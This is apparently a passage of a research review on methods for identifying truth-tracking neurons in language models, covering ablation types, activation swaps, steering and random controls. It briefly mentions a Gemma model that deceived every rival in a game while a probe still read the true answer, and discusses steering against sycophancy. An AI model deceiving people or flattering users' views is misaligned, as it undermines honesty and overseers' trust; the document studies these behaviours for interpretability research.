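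A search limited to the last token before the answer is therefore likely to find neurons from the binding stage. This is a particular concern for truth neurons selected with lettered options.

### Reading neurons before the mapping

The order of the two stages suggests a control for yes/no questions. Wong and colleagues' prompts show each letter before its text, so the model can already link the two when it reads an option. A yes/no prompt could instead state the claim first, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia," and then say whether to answer Yes or No if it is correct.

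These models compute the activations at each token from only that token and the ones before it. A neuron's activity at the full stop after the claim therefore can't depend on an instruction that comes later. The activity is the same for a given claim under all four combinations of question polarity and response mapping, so it doesn't track the word that the instruction will require.

The procedure would be as follows:

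1. Write matched true and false claims that end in the same token, with no mention of Yes, No or a question before them.
2. Record each neuron's activation at the full stop, then add the question and the mapping in all four combinations.
3. On half of the facts, select neurons whose early activation separates true from false. Keep this list fixed.
4. On the other half, test the same neurons at the full stop and again just before the answer, where the word that the model is about to say is also on record.

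The later measurement is necessary because a model can predict its answer early. True claims usually lead to Yes, so a neuron could start to signal Yes as soon as the model has read a true claim. That neuron would pass the early test, but under a swapped mapping it would then switch to following the required word.

| At the end of the claim | Just before the answer | Likely kind of neuron |
|---|---|---|
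| Separates true from false | Follows the claim under every mapping | Truth or belief neuron |
| Separates true from false | Follows the coming word | A neuron that prepares a default Yes, or one with two roles |
| Separates true from false | Does neither | A neuron whose signal others take over, or one that the model doesn't use |
| Doesn't separate them | Follows the claim under every mapping | Truth or belief neuron that responds only once there is a question |
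| Doesn't separate them | Follows the coming word | Answer-token neuron |

The fourth row is a reason not to discard neurons that fail the early test. Poulis and colleagues found that asking for an answer changes the truth direction, so some of the relevant processing may begin only once the question appears.

The same data can separate belief from fact. Multiplying each of the model's four answers about a claim by q and k turns it into a verdict on that claim. If all four verdicts agree, the model has a clear view. A model that always says Yes would give two verdicts each way, so a bias towards one word won't be mistaken for a belief. Researchers can then compare the neuron's early activation on true claims that the model rejects and false claims that it accepts. Popular misconceptions are a good source of both kinds of claim. They also help to rule out neurons that respond only to how probable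 the text is, which reading the activation early does not do.

An early signal may still not influence the answer. In Wong and colleagues' models, the overall winner could be read at the end of the options, but changing it there had almost no effect. Jayabahu found something similar even at the last token. In the Gemma model that deceived every rival, the mixed probe recovered the true bit perfectly, but pushing activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

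## What must an intervention show?

To find out whether a signal influences a model's answer, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. The usual evidence is that switching a neuron off lowers accuracy. But on yes/no questions, accuracy can fall while the model remains just as good at telling true claims from false ones.

### Losing accuracy without losing ability

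Suppose one neuron pushes the model towards No by the same amount on every question in the 200-question dataset. Switching it off leaves sensitivity (how well the model separates Yes questions from No questions) at 1.53 but moves the criterion (its threshold for saying Yes) from −0.51 to −1.2. The model then says Yes to about 98 of the 100 Yes questions instead of 90, and to about 67 of the 100 No questions instead of 40. Accuracy falls from 75 to about 65 per cent, although the neuron carried no information about any claim.

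Switching off a neuron that helps the model recognise true claims could cause the same fall in accuracy. If sensitivity drops to 0.90 and the criterion stays at −0.51, accuracy is also 65 per cent.

| | Yes questions right | No questions right | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 90 | 60 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Only the lean changes | 98 | 33 | 65% | 1.53 | −1.20 |
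| Only the ability changes | 83 | 48 | 65% | 0.90 | −0.51 |

An intervention that only makes the model lean more toward Yes will improve its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is Yes and greatly reduce it on those whose correct answer is No, while one that only weakens its ability to tell true from false will reduce both. A study therefore needs to report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, along with sensitivity and criterion. The accuracy drops that Li and colleagues measured after zeroing their truth neurons are overall figures, so they can't show whether the lean or the ability changed.

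The shift in the example doesn't require a powerful neuron. If the Yes-No margin has a standard deviation of 2 within each kind of question, a constant push of about 1.4 logits is enough. Conversely, removing a neuron that pushes towards Yes by about 1 logit would bring the criterion to zero and raise accuracy to 78 per cent. A researcher might then conclude that the neuron had been promoting falsehoods.

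With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate is about 0.2, so small losses are hard to detect. The margin gives a more precise measure than the answers do. A constant push moves every margin by the same amount, so it doesn't change how well the margin separates Yes questions from No questions, as measured by AUROC. In the example, the AUROC would stay at 0.86 if only the lean changed and fall to 0.74 if only the ability changed.

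### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers can remove a neuron's activity in several ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's value on another randomly chosen prompt.

These methods remove different things. Suppose that a truth neuron has the activation

$$a = b_0 + b_1 T$$

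where T is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. Zeroing the neuron removes both its constant level b₀ and its information about truth. Mean ablation over a balanced set of claims keeps b₀ and removes only b₁T. Resampling also keeps b₀, but it gives the neuron the truth value of another claim. Half the time that value is the same and nothing changes, and half the time it is the opposite.

If the neuron's effect on the margin is linear, resampling has the same average effect as mean ablation. Otherwise the two can differ. A neuron that is always at 3 for true claims and 1 for false ones has a mean of 2, a value it never takes naturally, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. Resampling avoids this because it uses only values the neuron takes naturally.

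A Yes-bias neuron contributes only a constant level of activation. Zero ablation removes that level and changes the model's criterion for answering Yes, but mean ablation and resampling preserve it, so they do almost nothing. If an effect appears only under zero ablation, the neuron was supplying something constant.

### Twelve neurons that the model needs

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the margin on lettered questions about capitals by 27 per cent. The result looked robust, since zeroing the same neurons had similar effects on rephrased questions and cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new ones. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even when the two options were swapped.

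But mean ablation had almost no effect, and the same was true of replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions, even questions with a different correct letter. The activations typically differed from their average by only 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53, so the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on.

That signal can't be a simple push towards the letter A, because removing such a push would have increased the margin whenever B was correct. Later layers may use it to scale the difference between the two letters. If zeroing the neurons shrinks every margin by 27 per cent, no answer changes and the AUROC stays the same.

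Neurons like these would do well on a sign-aligned score with a baseline of zero. Reporting the smaller of the two class scores would not exclude them, because they help whether the correct answer is Yes or No. They would score about zero if the baseline were each neuron's mean.

The same study includes a case in which the replaced values did carry content. It used two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, where the model must first work out Simba. Giving 12 neurons the values they have on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made Qwen3-1.7B answer the riddle with Simba. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the reply began with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of random neurons never flipped the preferred answer.

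Even here, values from an unrelated riddle also typically cut the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, so much of the reduction came from inserting values that didn't fit the question rather than from their content. A study that swaps activations therefore needs an unrelated source for comparison.

### Neurons that route instead of storing

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older language model, and claimed that these neurons store facts. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), Balogh tested the same method on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, using 20 prompts and only the last of the model's 12 layers.

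Balogh had already identified 27 neurons in that layer that seem to regulate its output. Some push towards common words such as "the" and "and", and others suppress unsuitable words. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons with the highest attribution for a prompt belonged to this group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, which shouldn't happen if each neuron stores a single fact.

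Zeroing the top 20 neurons also raised the probability of the correct word by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. Balogh concludes that attention brings in the fact and that the neurons only strengthen or weaken signals already present. A neuron with a high attribution influences the output but may not store anything.

This is a narrow result from a single author, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT. The rise in the correct word's probability after zeroing is also puzzling. For a single neuron, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals the drop that zeroing causes, so zeroing neurons that support the correct word should lower its probability. Either many of the selected neurons had negative attributions, or the neurons interact strongly.

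To tell a truth neuron from a routing neuron, we have to see whether the neuron's value changes with the truth of the claim and whether that change alters the answer. Finding that the same neurons matter across prompts is not enough, because we expect both kinds to matter for every claim.

### How the size of an ablation can look like self-repair

After an ablation, other parts of a model often seem to compensate, so some of the behaviour survives. This effect, called self-repair, makes ablations hard to interpret because a neuron can matter more than the drop in performance suggests. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair depends on how much the ablation changes the neuron's activation, and that nothing new becomes active.

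They studied True/False answers in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. If a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to the value v is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the neuron's values for the two statements, which removes the neuron's information about which one the model has read. A dose of −1 sets it to the neuron's value for the partner statement.

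Suppose a truth neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement is a dose of −2, so it signals falsehood more strongly than any false statement would. Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal. Zeroing therefore moves the model towards False on both statements, and some of the loss in accuracy will come from this shift in the criterion.

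Mean ablation has an average dose of about 0, but its dose for a single pair can be far from 0. If the overall mean is 2 and a pair's activations are 2.6 for the first statement and 2.4 for the second, mean ablation on the first statement has a dose of −5.

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict, which they call the core. They then measured how much later units contributed to the verdict at different doses. Of the 81 units they tested (neurons and other fixed directions in the weights), 68 followed a straight line:

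$$E(\lambda) = e_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Here, E is the unit's contribution to the correct verdict, e₀ is its contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the slope. γ was negative for 52 of the 68 units. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights because they work against the core in the unmodified model.

A counterweight with e₀ = 0 and γ = −1 subtracts 1 from the margin in the unmodified model, has no effect at a dose of 0, and adds 1 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared its effect only before and after the ablation would see the unit start to help once the core was gone, even though it followed the same rule throughout. Two studies that use different ablations could also report different amounts of repair for the same neuron.

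Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond a full swap. The researchers chose the units because their output vectors favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other units.

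The core is interesting for the search for truth neurons. Swapping its one or two neurons to their partner values reduced the difference in margin between true and false statements by 53 to 57 per cent, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core's share of the effect. But a swap reverses the neurons' signal rather than just removing it. If the response is linear, removing the signal would reduce the difference by only half as much, 26 to 28 per cent, which is still a lot for so few neurons.

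These results do not show whether the neurons track truth. Every prompt used the same wording and asked for True or False, and the analysis kept only pairs that the model judged correctly, so the truth of the statement and the answer word always changed together. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the core is neuron 11065 in layer 18, whose output raises "true" and "yes" and lowers "false". It could easily be an answer-token neuron, and changing the dose would not settle the question.

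### Swapping activity between questions

A stronger test is to copy a neuron's activity from one question into another, using questions in which truth and the answer word don't change together. The t × q × k design provides such questions by varying the claim, the wording of the question and the meaning of Yes and No.

The target question is "Is it correct that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", with Yes and No in their usual meanings, so the answer is Yes. Four other questions can supply the neuron's activity. Two are about a false claim but still require the answer Yes, and the other two are about the same true claim as the target but require No. The table gives the expected change in the target's Yes-No margin.

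| Source question | Its answer | Truth neuron | Answer-token neuron | Neuron for the answer's meaning | Neuron for the word "incorrect" | Yes-bias neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, "incorrect?", usual meanings | Yes | towards No | none | none | towards No | none |
| Sydney, "correct?", swapped meanings | Yes | towards No | none | towards No | none | none |
| Canberra, "incorrect?", usual meanings | No | none | towards No | towards No | towards No | none |
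| Canberra, "correct?", swapped meanings | No | none | towards No | none | none | none |

The first two rows are the most informative for truth neurons. The source and the target both have the answer Yes, so copying the source's answer can't move the model towards No. Copying a truth neuron's value from the source should, because that value represents a false claim and the target question asks whether the claim is correct.

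Each kind of neuron in the table has a different pattern only when a study uses all four sources. With only the first and third, for example, we couldn't distinguish an answer-token neuron from one that follows the answer's meaning. A neuron that combines truth and answer word should have some effect in every row, and the sizes of the effects in the top and bottom halves would show how much of each it carries.

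Neither a Yes-bias neuron nor a neuron that the model doesn't use for its answer has an effect in any row. Zeroing each neuron can distinguish them, because only zeroing the Yes-bias neuron should change the criterion.

The test also needs a source that differs from the target in none of the three respects, such as "Is it correct that Paris is the capital of France?" That swap should change nothing. Any change it does cause measures the damage from mixing two questions, and the other results have to exceed it. Repeating the test with Sydney in the target question is a further check, because a truth neuron should then move the margin towards Yes.

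To judge the size of an effect, researchers can compare it with the full difference that a change in truth makes:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{swapped}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{false}}}$$

Here Δ is the Yes-No margin. The subscripts stand for the unmodified target, the target after the swap, and the same question about Sydney. A share of 1 means the neuron accounts for the whole difference, and 0 means it accounts for none. A single neuron may have a small share and still track truth.

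As with readings of activity, the labels should follow the words the model outputs, which may not be the required ones. If intervening on a neuron at the last token has no effect, the neuron may still matter earlier, for example at the end of the claim.

### Swaps in two studies of negation

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used a similar method with pairs of open questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models often gave the same answer to both questions. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 29 to 63 per cent of the cases where the model had answered the original question correctly.

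For the intervention, Yoon and colleagues looked at cases where Gemma 3 12B changed its answer, for example from Madrid to Paris. On training questions, they estimated how much each neuron's change in activity favoured the new answer over the old one and chose the top 256 neurons. They then took new questions and, on each negated version, set those same neurons to the values they had on the plain version.

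Intervening on the selected neurons moved the gap between the two answers 24.7 per cent of the way back to its value without the negation. Intervening on random neurons moved it 0.1 per cent on average over five sets, each with the same number of neurons in every layer as the selected set. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 22.0 per cent for the selected neurons and −0.3 per cent for random ones.

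The researchers also measured each answer separately. Restoring the old values raised the log probability of the original answer by 4.05 and lowered that of the alternative by 2.47. Doubling the change caused by negation lowered the log probability of both answers, the original by 8.26 and the alternative by 1.06. Doubling therefore favored the alternative because it lowered the original answer more. The gap between the two log probabilities would not have shown that both fell, just as overall accuracy does not show a shift between Yes and No.

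A search for truth neurons can also select neurons on separate questions, exchange real values and use layer-matched controls. It would need different pairs, though, because adding "not" changed the question and the answer together. The 256 neurons could respond to the negation, to the coming answer or to both. Yoon and colleagues found that many of them promote particular answers within a category, which suggests that they respond at least partly to the answer.

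In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) separated variables that usually change together. Their task gives the model an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model has to reply T, F or U, for true, false or undetermined. Each sentence has a raw polarity, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negative. The relative polarity is the product of the two, so it is +1 when both sentences are affirmative or both are negative. If the two sentences also describe the same event, the answer is T.

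Changing one sentence reverses its raw polarity and the relative polarity. Changing both sentences reverses both raw polarities but not the relative one. A signal that follows the relative polarity should therefore change the answer after the first kind of swap but not after the second.

Doan and colleagues ran these swaps on activity in learned 64-dimensional subspaces of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, so the results don't concern single neurons. For each variable, they reported the lowest success rate across all the checks so that a good average couldn't hide a failure.

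| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, before answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Raw polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The models seem to represent each sentence's polarity where they read it and to keep mainly the result of the comparison for the answer. But the letter T always stood for true, so the experiment can't distinguish relative polarity from the decision that the claim is true, as the researchers acknowledge, or from the letter the model is about to write. Swapping the meanings of T and F would help distinguish relative polarity from the letter.

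A test also needs swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, because swaps that should reverse it can give an almost perfect result on their own, as they would have in one check by Doan and colleagues. They took the relative-polarity signal from prompts in which the two sentences described different events, so that the answer was U, and put it into prompts in which the events matched. When the source had the opposite relative polarity, the answer reversed more than 99 per cent of the time, as predicted. When the source had the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1 to 13.5 per cent of cases.

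### A direction that moved agreement in general

An intervention can also work as intended on the cases that motivated it but have the same effect on cases where that effect is harmful. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports this for an attempt to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. The method was steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it writes.

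Buchan computed the direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. The test presented both sides of each topic. For example, the user thought that cats are better than dogs in one prompt and the opposite in another. Each prompt asked the model to answer YES or NO.

On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89 per cent. But it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 or 20 per cent depending on how Buchan grouped the results. A test that used only the false versions of those statements would have shown no harm, because the model had almost never agreed with them and its agreement could hardly fall.

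Buchan rejects the idea that the direction is simply a push from YES to NO because agreement fell by very different amounts for the two groups of statements, although the model had originally agreed with them at similar rates, 93 and 96 per cent. But rates this close to 100 per cent can hide large differences in the margin of Yes over No, which weakens the argument. A model with a margin of 3 says Yes about 95 per cent of the time, and one with a margin of 8 almost always does. A push of 4 towards No lowers the first rate to 27 per cent and the second only to 98 per cent. The direction could therefore be a constant push that flips answers about opinions with small margins and leaves most answers about facts with large margins unchanged.

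The same mistake is possible with a candidate truth neuron. If doubling its activity makes a model reject more falsehoods, the neuron may only push the model towards answering No, whether the claim is true or false. The test has to include true claims and report margins. It also needs reversed questions, which Buchan's test lacked, because without them agreeing with a claim always means answering Yes.

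### Choosing random controls

Most of these studies compare the selected neurons with random ones. This comparison is more informative when the random neurons are otherwise similar to the selected ones. For example, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked for important neurons in six language models trained further on medicine. They flattened each neuron's output vector by giving all its entries the same size, and compared the effect on the margin with the effect of doing the same to random neurons. They matched only the number of neurons, which they note doesn't control for layer or for the size of the output weights.

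In a separate test, mean ablation of each selected set lowered accuracy on a medical exam by 6 to 28 percentage points. The test had no random set for comparison, so we don't know how much of that loss would occur after ablating a few dozen random neurons.

For yes/no questions, a random set should match the selected neurons in four ways:

- **Number.** Removing more neurons usually does more damage.
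- **Layer.** A late neuron acts on the answer more directly than an early one, and fewer layers remain to respond to its removal.
- **Activity.** Zeroing a neuron that is already near zero does nothing. For swaps, the random neurons should also vary between questions about as much as the selected ones do.
- **Output weight on Yes and No.** For a given activation, this weight sets the size of the neuron's direct effect on the margin.

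When choosing random neurons for comparison, matching them to the selected neurons on output weight matters most. Few neurons write strongly to Yes or No, so an ordinary random set contains hardly any of them, and a set of answer-token neurons would easily have a larger effect. If random neurons with the same activity and output weight have the same effect as the selected neurons, the selected neurons may just be ones that write Yes or No. A truth neuron that acts through later layers can have a small direct weight, but it should have a larger effect than the random neurons matched to it.

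The overall size of a neuron's output is a poor guide to how much zeroing it will affect the model's predictions. In Balogh's study of GPT-2 Small, five neurons supplied 54 per cent of the last MLP's output (measured by length) on one class of tokens, but zeroing them made the model's predictions only 0.2 per cent worse. Ten others supplied 23 per cent, and zeroing them made the predictions 1.3 per cent worse.

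The number of random sets limits how strong a conclusion can be. If the selected set has a larger effect than all n random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/(n + 1). Yoon and colleagues used five sets, so that probability is about 17 per cent by rank alone, although a difference as large as 24.7 against 0.1 is hard to attribute to chance. Reaching 1 per cent takes 99 sets. Close matches can also be scarce, because few neurons may be both very active and strongly associated with Yes, so a study should report how close its matches are.

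Comparing the selected neurons with random ones tests whether the choice of neurons matters, but not whether the information in them matters, as the results for the 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B showed. To test the information, researchers have to keep the selected neurons and give them values from questions with the same truth value, wording and answer.
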